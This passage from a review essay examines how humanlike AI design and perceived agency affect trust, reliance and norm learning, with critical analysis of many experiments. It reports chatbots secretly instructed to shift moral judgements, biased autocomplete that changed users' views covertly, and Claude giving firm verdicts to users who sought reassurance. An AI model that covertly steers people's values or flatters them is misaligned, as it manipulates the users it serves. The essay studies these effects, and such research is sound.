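The voice helps the user if the assistant is good but harms them if it is bad. In every row, the user follows more wrong answers than before and is no better at telling good advice from bad. So an experiment that shows only that people trust a humanlike machine more doesn't show whether they are better off.

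Good manners may have a similar effect to the voice in this example. In a 2004 flight-simulation study, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller concluded that a computer's good etiquette, such as not interrupting, could compensate for low reliability (described in Frazier, McCurry and colleagues, 2022, *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*).

### What humanlike design changes

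There is some evidence that humanlike features increase trust. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affected how well it drove. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) found a medium-sized benefit overall in a meta-analysis of 78 studies of humanlike robots. But most of the studies measured how people saw the robots, and the benefit did not extend to performance on tasks.

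For chatbots, speech seems to matter more than the word "I". In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model. It answered in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People who heard speech saw the model as more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered perceived risk in only one context.

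*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations of American adults using the same two variations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, found the system less humanlike, competent and trustworthy than older people did. Speech again raised ratings of humanlikeness and accuracy, with no sign that it affected one generation more than another. The system's use of "I" again made no general difference.

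If perceived agency explained these results, one might expect saying "I" to matter at least as much as having a voice, since it more directly suggests someone who thinks and chooses. But chatbots say "I" so routinely that people may no longer notice it. People may also find information more convincing when they both read and hear it, whoever seems to be speaking. These results are ratings, so they measure trust rather than reliance.

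Humanlike design might also affect how people respond to a machine's mistakes. In three experiments reported in *Almost human* (de Visser et al., 2016), people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers fell less, especially when uncertainty was higher. These differences largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust in humanlike ways. Resilient trust may be useful after an isolated mistake, but because these advisers were getting worse, it could also have led people to follow bad advice for longer.

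In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tried to replicate this finding with a task closer to teaching. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from four advisers (a computer, a smart speaker, a robot and a human), whose accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The researchers found little evidence that trust in any adviser was resilient. However, each participant guessed only about six words with each adviser at each level of accuracy. Participants also met all four advisers, so seeing one fail may have made them warier of the others.

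### A more humanlike chatbot in six countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as humanlike and 75% as conscious. Yet when people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Some may not have thought about whether it was conscious until they read the question.

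The researchers then varied the chatbot's design for 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. One group used a chatbot with a name, a human emoji, informal wording and an uneven response speed. A second group used one that was warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions. A third used a chatbot with both sets of features, and a fourth used one with neither.

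Together, the two sets of features raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). They did not reliably change how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed. People sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one.

But they did not trust it more. In a trust game with real rewards, each person decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. On average, people entrusted almost the same number to the most and least humanlike versions, and the researchers could rule out a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations. This fits epistemic vigilance, the theory that people weigh a source's competence and honesty, because the more humanlike chatbot did not seem more competent.

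However, a trust game tests whether people expect fair treatment, not whether they would follow advice. The questionnaire also had no item about making choices or having intentions, so we don't know how much the design changed perceived agency.

The effect may also vary by country. In Brazil, humanlike design raised self-reported trust, while in Japan the version with a name and informal wording but little warmth lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity. They treat these results as exploratory because only about 100 people in each country used each version. Six countries, three humanlike versions and six outcomes make 108 comparisons, and about five would be significant by chance even if the design had no effect.

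### Beliefs about consciousness and intelligence

People may trust a machine more if they think it has one kind of mind and less if they think it has another. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 American adults in July and August 2024. In each of 40 rounds, participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They then saw an answer, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their own. The supposed ChatGPT answers actually came from people who had done the task earlier, so the researchers knew exactly how accurate those answers were.

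The participants also rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100, before or after the task. They rated its consciousness at 22 on average, and 43% gave it the lowest possible score. Ten other items, such as memory, reasoning and planning, made up an intelligence score, which averaged 59. Ten more, such as fear, happiness and guilt, made up a score for perceived experience, which averaged 12.

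When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often. Among people who attributed almost no experience to it, rating its intelligence 10 points higher was associated with switching about 3 percentage points more often. People who attributed more experience to it switched less, although this relationship was weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased.

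People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not take more of its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Yet these people said they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). A survey alone would have suggested that belief in machine consciousness makes people rely on machines more, but their choices suggested the opposite.

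The task also shows why relying more on advice is not always better. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own, so switching only raised their accuracy from 62.7% to 63.1%. People who happened to receive more accurate advice did not follow it more. The researchers never told them the right answers, so they had little chance to learn how much to trust the advice.

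The intelligence score is hard to interpret as evidence about perceived agency because four of its ten items (choosing, deciding, considering and planning) are close to agency, while others, such as knowing and memory, concern competence. Participants might have taken ChatGPT's advice because it seemed to decide things for itself or because it seemed to know about countries. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with companion, tool and machine videos, ratings that included intentions and free will did not predict reliance, which suggests that seeming knowledgeable matters more than seeming to decide.

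Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, also found that people can trust a model more without seeing it as more humanlike. Across more than 2,000 interactions, this happened when the model seemed competent. When it seemed warm and seemed to understand their thinking, people trusted it more and also saw it as more humanlike. The second result need not conflict with the weak negative effect of perceived experience in the population task, because a chatbot can seem warm without seeming to feel anything, and because Kadambi and colleagues measured perceptions of trust rather than whether people changed their answers.

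### Why the correlation does not show what came first

There are at least three ways to explain why people who thought ChatGPT was intelligent took its advice more often. Their belief may have led them to take the advice. Taking the advice may have led them to think ChatGPT was intelligent, since people like to think they had a good reason for what they did. Or they may have found ChatGPT useful in the past, which gave them both a high opinion of it and a habit of accepting its answers.

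Colombatto and colleagues found some evidence against the second explanation. They randomly assigned participants to rate ChatGPT before or after the task, and the average intelligence rating was almost the same in both groups (58 before, 60 after). So 40 rounds of advice don't seem to have changed people's opinion much, though years of earlier use still could have.

A shared cause could also explain the negative results. People who often used companion apps, such as Replika, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. These people may be more inclined to see minds in machines and less interested in quiz questions. Belief in consciousness could then go with taking less advice without causing it. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to interventions that change their beliefs about a machine, then measure how much they rely on it.

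### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot had no detectable overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire for company on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

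In the chatbot group, people who wanted company more on the first day later saw Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike also said it had affected their social interactions and relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano concluded that anthropomorphism was a mediator, meaning that wanting company increased these reported effects by leading people to see Replika as more humanlike.

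A mediation analysis estimates how much of a relationship passes through such a step. Let *X* be the desire for company, *M* anthropomorphism and *Y* the reported social impact. The analysis fits two equations:

*M* = *aX* + error

*Y* = *c′X* + *bM* + error

The product *ab* is the indirect effect, the part of the total effect that passes through anthropomorphism, and *c′* is the direct effect, the remaining part. Guingrich and Graziano estimated *a* at 0.54 and *b* at 0.30, which gives an indirect effect of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33). The direct effect was 0.13 and not statistically significant. On this reading, a little over half of the total effect of 0.29 passed through anthropomorphism.

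That reading is correct only if nothing else affects both anthropomorphism and reported impact, and if reported impact does not itself affect anthropomorphism. Suppose instead that anthropomorphism has no effect whatever, and that a general enthusiasm for the chatbot, *E*, which has nothing to do with the desire for company, raises both:

*M* = 0.54*X* + *E* + error

*Y* = 0.29*X* + *E* + error

If *E* accounts for 30% of the variation in *M* that *X* leaves unexplained, the mediation analysis will estimate *b* at 0.30 and *c′* at 0.13, the same values Guingrich and Graziano found. Their estimates are therefore consistent both with anthropomorphism having an effect and with it having none.

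Causation could also run the other way, since people who felt Replika was helping them may have begun to see it as more of a person. The surveys measured anthropomorphism and social impact at the same time, so they cannot show which changed first.

The word games are another reason for caution, because people who attributed more humanlike qualities to the games also reported a larger social impact, with almost the same coefficient as for the chatbot (*b* = 0.31). The impact score measured only how far an answer was from neutral, whether the effect was good or bad, so people who tend to give strong answers might have scored high on both measures. This is probably not the whole explanation, because by day 21 anthropomorphism correlated with a more positive impact in the chatbot group (0.71) but not reliably in the games group (0.16).

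Random assignment does not solve this problem in either study. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned only the daily task, while the three quantities in the mediation analysis varied naturally within the chatbot group. In their car study, Waytz and colleagues varied the humanlike features as well as measuring anthropomorphism, but a voice might make a car seem more humanlike and, separately, more competent. If only competence affected trust, anthropomorphism could still appear to be the mediator.

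A mediation analysis can count against an explanation more easily than it can prove one. If the desire for company had been unrelated to anthropomorphism, as it was for the word games, Guingrich and Graziano would have had to give up their explanation. Even a firmer result would reveal little about perceived agency specifically, because agency was only one of four scales in their measure of anthropomorphism, alongside experience, consciousness and humanlikeness.

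### When a machine's conduct changes how people see it

Perceived agency can also result from a machine's behavior. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) had 80 people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a Nao robot that an experimenter controlled from another room. After two of its losses, the robot changed its hand gesture and announced that it had won. This happened for one group only. For the other groups, it responded to those losses by swearing, insulting the player, or just pausing to stretch its hand.

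Players reacted most to the cheating. They spoke 35% of all their words in the two rounds when it happened, and 7% in the rounds when the robot stretched its hand. Two rounds out of 30 is also about 7%, so the stretching does not seem to have prompted extra talk.

Afterwards, players described the cheating robot as an agent with beliefs, intentions or desires more often than they did the stretching robot. The swearing and insulting robots did not differ reliably from either one. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment does not establish that cheating prompts such descriptions more than swearing or insults do.

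Players also rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest than the other three. Cheating therefore raised perceived agency but lowered trust. This makes sense if people base their trust in an agent on what they think it intends, and players thought the cheating robot intended to win unfairly.

Yasuda and colleagues discuss one reason breaking a norm might reveal a mind. The norm is enough to explain why someone puts an empty cup in a bin, but if they drop it in the street, we look for an explanation in the person, such as laziness.

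Frazier and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They showed 122 people a video of a robot that either followed or broke a norm. In one scenario it joined or jumped a queue, and in another it kept its distance from someone in a lift or crowded them. On a seven-point scale, people rated the norm-following robot as acting more intentionally (6.14 against 5.41) and as more aware of what it was doing (5.83 against 4.88). They also trusted it more, by 1.1 points for its performance and 1.8 points for its morals on a scale from 0 to 7.

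The apparent purpose of each robot's behavior may explain why these results differ. The cheating robot changed its gesture just when that would turn a loss into a win, which is hard to see as an accident. A robot that jumps a queue may have failed to notice it, but joining the end suggests that the robot understood what the people were doing.

Frazier and colleagues also found that people who attributed more agency to the robot had more trust in its performance (a correlation of 0.34) and its morals (0.24). But they combined the two groups, and the norm-following robot got higher ratings for agency and both kinds of trust. A rough calculation from the group differences suggests that this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.1. The rest could reflect an effect of perceived agency, or a tendency among some people to give high ratings to everything.

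In experiments on norm learning, a robot may seem more like an agent because it demonstrates a rule or objects when someone breaks it. If researchers ask participants how they perceive the robot only at the end, they may mistake an effect of the lesson for a cause of learning. They should therefore ask beforehand as well.

### From factual advice to norms

Findings about factual advice probably carry over best to conventions that a machine reports. To a newcomer, "people here eat lunch at noon" is a fact about a group. Researchers can check the machine's accuracy by asking the group's members, so trust in its reports can be calibrated in the usual way. But believing that the machine is generally intelligent may matter less than it did for advice about country populations, because someone can think a chatbot is brilliant and still doubt that it knows when their colleagues eat.

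Calibration is harder to apply to moral norms because people disagree about which answers are right, so there may be no agreed way to score the machine. People may also want something other than knowledge from a moral adviser. Frazier and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Boyoung Kim and colleagues gave people moral advice meant to deter cheating. People were more willing to accept the advice from a human than from a Nao robot. Perceived agency could explain this, but so could other differences between a person and a robot.

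Perceived experience might even have opposite effects on learning facts and learning norms. Someone who thinks a machine can feel hurt might doubt its arithmetic but care more about its disapproval. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

Accepting ChatGPT's answer about the population of Colombia is also closer to compliance than to norm learning. Researchers could adapt Colombatto and colleagues' task by replacing the countries with customs of a group participants are about to join. They would then remove the chatbot and ask participants what members do, whether members ought to do it, and whether they would follow the custom themselves. If perceived intelligence predicted only the first answer and perceived experience predicted the others, studies of factual advice would be a poor guide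 to how people learn norms from machines.

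## Influence measured without varying perceived agency

Many researchers have measured how much machines change people's opinions, moral judgements or habits without varying how much the machine seems to be an agent. Either everyone in these experiments uses the same chatbot, or some people use it and others don't. The three-week trial of a companion chatbot used the second design, and its comparison group played word games. Because these studies, unlike label experiments, do not vary what people believe about the machine, they cannot show how much of its influence, if any, depends on perceived agency.

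These studies can still show how large a machine's influence is and how long it lasts. If a machine influences people who would hardly think of it as an agent, perceived agency isn't necessary for that kind of influence.

### Five-minute conversations about right and wrong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong judge eight acts. In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly. In another, a teacher hit a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral each act was and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated the acts a third time.

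For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's mind. If the participant had rated the act above 5, it encouraged leniency, for example by asking what pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it encouraged strictness, for example by drawing attention to foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four acts, it made small talk, such as asking whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. The table shows the average immorality ratings from participants who returned. The chatbot had encouraged only 26 of them to be stricter.

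| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Encouraged leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

When the chatbot encouraged strictness, ratings of immorality rose by 1.25 points, and when it encouraged leniency, they fell by half a point. Both changes remained two weeks later. Ratings of punishment changed less consistently. With both directions combined, they shifted slightly toward the chatbot's position at first, but this effect had disappeared by the follow-up. Punishing an act is closer to enforcing a norm than judging it immoral is, so the chatbot may have affected people's moral judgements more than their willingness to enforce norms.

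The main problem is that the participant's own starting rating determined which way the chatbot pushed: down from high ratings and up from low ones. Someone who usually rates an act at 6 but happens to give it an 8 will probably rate it lower next time, whatever happens in between, because of regression to the mean. That drift would look like persuasion by the chatbot. The small-talk average can't reveal it, because it combines high and low starting ratings, whose drifts cancel out.

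Teng and colleagues say supplementary analyses rule out this explanation. They split the small-talk ratings by whether they began above or below 5, and compared each set with the persuasive conversations that began on the same side. Only the persuasive conversations had changed ratings immediately afterwards, and the difference was significant for both strictness (p = 0.008) and leniency (p = 0.045).

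The two-week result is less secure. Between the second and third ratings, the high small-talk ratings also fell (p = 0.005), while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets also narrowed. They do not report how much each set changed between the first and last ratings, which would be the most useful comparison.

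Small talk is also a poor control, even for measuring the immediate effect. A participant who has spent five minutes talking about dogs and cats has no reason to reconsider the manager and can repeat the earlier rating. Thinking about the manager for five minutes might moderate an extreme rating without any persuasion. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the act even-handedly, or one that pushed some ratings away from the middle.

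Teng and colleagues also say that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the ratings that the chatbot had changed did not move significantly further in that time, and some of the reported effect sizes do not fit the other statistics. For an index that combines both directions, the reported effect rose from 0.18 standard deviations to 0.41, while the test statistics fell from 3.51 to 2.08, which for paired data implies effects of about 0.49 and then 0.31. The follow-up effect for strictness is 2.07 in the abstract and 2.27 in the text. The changes in points on the nine-point scale are a safer guide.

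The chatbot also probably did not change deeply held values. The researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, to leave room for change in both directions. The pilot group's average confidence in its judgements ranged from about 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9, depending on the act. The experiment also does not show that chatbots have a more lasting influence than people. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days, but none of their participants discussed the acts with a human.

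Every participant used the same chatbot, with the same name and logo. A printed list of the chatbot's questions might have changed their ratings as much as the chatbot did.

### Arguing about defence spending

A machine might also have more influence on people whose values it appears to share. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans rate from 1 to 8 whether the government should spend less or more on defence. Participants then discussed the subject with a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral, and afterwards rated defence spending again.

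Average support for spending fell by 0.44 points after people talked to the pro-cuts chatbot and by 0.25 after they talked to the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Support rose by 0.18 points after they talked to the pro-increase chatbot, a significant difference from the neutral one. Wise and colleagues concluded that a chatbot persuades people who share the values it expresses and can push others the opposite way, which they call a backfire effect. The table shows how many people changed their ratings.

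| Participants | Chatbot | Raised rating | Lowered rating | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | For cuts | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| Conservatives | Neutral | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Conservatives | For increases | 48% | 12% | 39% |
| Liberals | For cuts | 11% | 35% | 54% |
| Liberals | Neutral | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| Liberals | For increases | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The evidence for backfire is weak. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their ratings after the chatbot argued for cuts, but so did 9 of 35 after talking to a neutral chatbot. The difference is about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −13 to 30). Wise and colleagues also count 32 of 62 liberals as backfiring against the chatbot that argued for increases. Those 32 kept their original rating, though some argued for it more fiercely. Of the 62, 7 lowered their rating, a slightly smaller share than with the neutral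 chatbot. But many liberals had started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to go lower.

Shared values do not clearly explain who was persuaded either. With the chatbot that argued for increases, the share of people who raised their ratings was higher than with the neutral one by about 23 percentage points among conservatives and 24 among liberals. Only the chatbot that argued for cuts was more persuasive with the side one would expect. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of values from that of argument, because the two partisan chatbots were instructed to persuade people of opposite conclusions.

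A few participants swore at their chatbot. They may have seen it as an opponent, but people also swear at printers.

### A robot's question

A machine may weaken a norm without arguing against it. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students are present. The robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. The person says Alice, and the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden. Many robots would respond like this because their software asks for clarification of an ambiguous order before checking whether the order is acceptable.

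In earlier experiments that Jackson and Williams summarise, people who had observed such an exchange were more likely to think the robot considered the act permissible, and they also judged the act more permissible themselves. Jackson and Williams explain the first result with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people assume that a cooperative speaker asks only for information that matters. If the robot would refuse to punch anyone, it doesn't matter which student the person meant, so asking implies that it would punch one of them.

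Perceived agency could matter here, because the question implies willingness only if the robot seems to have a reason for asking. Someone who knew that the software asks automatically could not infer from the question what the robot would do. But Jackson and Williams do not describe an experiment that tested this. The question may also have made the order seem more routine, in which case a paper form with boxes for "Alice" and "Bob" might have the same effect.

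Jackson and Williams also wrote software that checks each possible meaning of an order, so that the robot asks only about the acceptable ones. If none is acceptable, the robot explains why it can't comply. In their own experiment, this prevented both problems. The software changed what the robot said, so the result doesn't show whether the robot's question would affect people who didn't see it as an agent.

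### Suggestions in a text box

Autocomplete is a better example of influence without an obvious agent. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw a language model suggest continuations in grey text, and the researchers had set up the model to favour one side.

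People who saw suggestions were about twice as likely to argue the side the suggestions favoured as people who wrote unaided. They still wrote, on average, 63% of their sentences entirely themselves. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose suggestions favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Suggestions for and against social media each shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations in the direction they favoured.

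Jakesch and colleagues presented the assistant as a tool and gave it no personality. They judged from participants' comments that people had not felt obliged to follow its suggestions. This informal check is one of the few pieces of evidence in this research on whether a sense of obligation accompanied attitude change. They did not measure perceived agency, although the suggestions appeared letter by letter, with small random delays, to feel like writing with a partner. Most participants also said that the assistant had expertise, so some of its influence could have come from perceived competence.

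*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised tests moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested text changed their attitudes. The suggestions also changed attitudes more than a list of the model's arguments that other participants read before writing, so the arguments alone cannot explain the effect.

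In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's views weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants before the writing task that the suggestions were biased, and told others immediately after it. Neither disclosure reduced the change in attitude.

This is surprising, because telling people that a chatbot had been instructed to persuade them roughly halved its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The warnings differed in wording and detail, which may fully explain the different results. Another possibility is that people can discount what a persuader tells them once they know its motive, but don't experience a suggestion that finishes their own sentence as something they are being told. If so, epistemic vigilance, or checking whether a source is competent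 and honest, would offer little protection.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this influence might work. People using an opinionated assistant begin to judge and develop the ideas it offers, instead of searching their memory for ideas as they would when writing alone. Even if they reject a suggestion, they have spent time thinking about it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may also infer their opinions from what they have written, or adjust them to match it. None of these explanations requires the writer to see the assistant as an agent, though the experiments did not test which is right.

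People can also pick up a bias from a machine that only gives answers. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces, participants first judged faces on their own for 150 rounds. They began with a slight tendency to answer "more sad", which soon disappeared. It returned over the next 300 rounds, when they could also see a biased classifier's answers. The classifier did not argue or converse, but participants knew it was an AI.

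### Words people pick up from chatbots

Everyday speech also seems to have changed since chatbots became popular. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours, using data that now run to April 2026. They kept only unscripted conversations, about 825,000 episodes, because written text may contain words that a chatbot supplied and the author never uses.

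One such word, "delve", appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release than the researchers estimated it would have without ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). They based this estimate on a combination of other words whose use had followed the same path before the release. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found a similar rise in such words in talks at machine-learning conferences, though speakers may prepare these talks in writing.

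The podcast speakers could have picked up these words from other people rather than directly from a chatbot, so Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two possible words for each of several things, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

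If people do not notice they are copying the chatbot, they cannot be deciding whether it deserves to be copied, so it is unlikely that they consciously judged whether it had a mind. They may still have paid it more attention because it was a partner in a game, and the researchers did not compare the chatbot with captions that used the same words. The test also took place within a single session.

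Saying "mug" is a habit, and nothing suggests that participants thought other people should say it too. People did eventually turn against "delve". Its use fell after mid-2024, and across podcasts of all kinds it ended up 35% below the level expected without ChatGPT. By then, the press and social media had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and newer versions of ChatGPT used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoided it so as not to seem inauthentic. If they are right, people picked up the word from a machine without noticing and later learned from other people that they should avoid it.

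### Asking a chatbot who is right

Outside experiments, some people ask chatbots directly for moral judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team had language models rate and summarise the conversations to protect users' privacy.

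The researchers looked for users who handed over moral judgements to Claude. They called a case severe if a user did this systematically, for example by saying they trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, or 150 to 1,500 of those analysed. They also rated conversations for distorted beliefs about reality and for handing over personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of these three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software.

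In conversations with a moderate or severe risk to moral judgement, users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong". Claude often gave a firm verdict, such as calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative", and users seldom disagreed. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the ones with at least a moderate risk got more approval than average. Users may therefore have wanted reassurance as much as guidance.

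Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values. They could have missed such cases, because they saw each conversation on its own and usually relied on the user expressing regret before it ended. The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a rating of "mild" would be within one level of three of them. The results may not apply to other chatbots.

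Some users treated Claude as an authority with better judgement than their own, most often as an expert or mentor. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions, although some of this was role play. Conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority were more likely to contain signs of actual harm. But people in trouble may both defer more and come to more harm, so this does not show that deference caused the harm.

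Treating something as an authority is also different from seeing it as an agent. A person who asks Claude whether they were wrong to read a partner's messages may want to know what most people would think, in which case they are using it as an informant about other people, much like an advice column. If they want Claude itself to forgive them, they are treating it as someone whose approval matters. The same question could mean either, and the researchers could not ask users which they meant.

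### Can a machine create an obligation without seeming to be an agent?

In the writing and vocabulary experiments, people's attitudes and habits changed although they mostly did not notice the machine's influence. In the writing experiments, the machine appeared only as grey text. This suggests that a machine can influence people without seeming like an agent. Since norms depend on shared attitudes and habits, a machine may be able to teach norms without seeming like an agent too.

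Even if a machine can influence people who don't perceive it as an agent, perceiving it as one might still increase its influence.

The last step of the argument is also questionable, because habits and attitudes may spread without a perceived agent while a sense of obligation does not. Feeling obliged to queue means thinking that other people could fairly complain if you pushed in. A text box can't complain, and someone who starts writing more favourably about social media does not learn from this that anybody expects it of them. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, participants' attitudes changed, but they apparently felt no duty to follow the suggestions. The evidence is thin, though, because hardly any of these researchers asked people what they felt obliged to do or expected of others.

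This reply is too strong if it covers every kind of "ought". Someone who turns against the death penalty after seeing biased suggestions has changed their mind about what the state ought to do, and no agent had to tell them. The reply is more plausible for conventions, which depend on what a group expects. Even then, the agent can be someone other than the machine. A "No shoes" sign creates an obligation because readers assume someone put it there and would mind if people ignored it.

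A habit that starts with a machine can also come to feel obligatory later, because of other people. Suppose a company's email program keeps suggesting that replies begin with "Thanks for your patience", and after a year most of the staff write this without thinking. A new employee who has never used the program notices the habit and soon finds emails without the phrase rude. Nobody saw the program as an agent, but the new employee learned the norm from colleagues.

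## What the findings imply for AI influence on human values

If machines can change what people approve of, or what they think others approve of, whoever controls the machines could influence the values of many people at once. Humanlike design may greatly increase that influence, or it may matter far less than what a machine says, how often, and to how many people. Recent laws in the EU, California and China mostly concern machines that seem human, so it matters whether the evidence supports that focus.

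### The argument from humanlike AI

The case for special concern about humanlike AI runs roughly as follows:

1. People treat humanlike AI systems as agents.
2. People learn norms from agents.
3. A few AI systems talk to a very large number of people.
4. So the makers of humanlike AI, and anyone who misuses it, have unusual power over people's values.

People treat chatbots as agents to some extent, but how much they appear to depends on how researchers ask. Most people in the ten-country study rated GPT-4o as conscious when asked, yet almost nobody raised the subject unprompted. Designers also have limited control over these perceptions. In the six-country experiment, humanlike features made GPT-4o seem only slightly more human, perhaps because a fluent chatbot already seems quite human.

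People learn norms from other people, but the argument also depends on their learning norms better from a machine when it seems more like an agent. The die-rolling experiment came closest to testing this. Advice changed beliefs about lying, with no detectable difference between an AI adviser and a human one. In the debates about COVID-19, the chatbot was more persuasive when labeled as human, but perceived agency did not seem to explain why. These experiments don't rule out a modest effect of perceived agency, but none of them demonstrates one.

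A few systems talk to very many people, but a system can reach millions without moving them all in the same direction. The effects of ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on the trolley problem, for instance, would have partly cancelled out across users. To shift many people's values in one direction, a system has to favour one side consistently, either because someone makes it do so or because its training does so by accident, as seems to have happened with the word "delve".

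When a system does favour one side, it can shift average values much further if people all rely on it than if they rely on many different sources. Suppose 1,000 equally popular newspaper columnists each shift their readers' values, typically by 0.2 standard deviations, in unrelated directions. Most of these shifts cancel, so the average across all readers moves by only about 0.2/√1000, or 0.006. If everyone listens instead to one AI system with a bias of the same typical size, the average moves by about 0.2, roughly 30 times as much. The columnists are agents, so the larger shift in this example comes from having one source instead of many, not from perceived agency.

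### The case for equal concern about plain tools

According to a rival argument, a machine's influence comes mostly from the quality, repetition and reach of its messages. If so, a plain tool that delivers the same messages as often to as many people has nearly as much influence as a humanlike one, and deserves as much concern.

Several experiments fit this view. Biased writing suggestions changed people's attitudes even when people were warned about the bias, and GPT-4o's evidence against conspiracy theories was about as persuasive when labeled as coming from an AI as when labeled as coming from an expert. Repetition also seems to matter, since people gradually picked up a classifier's bias in judging faces.

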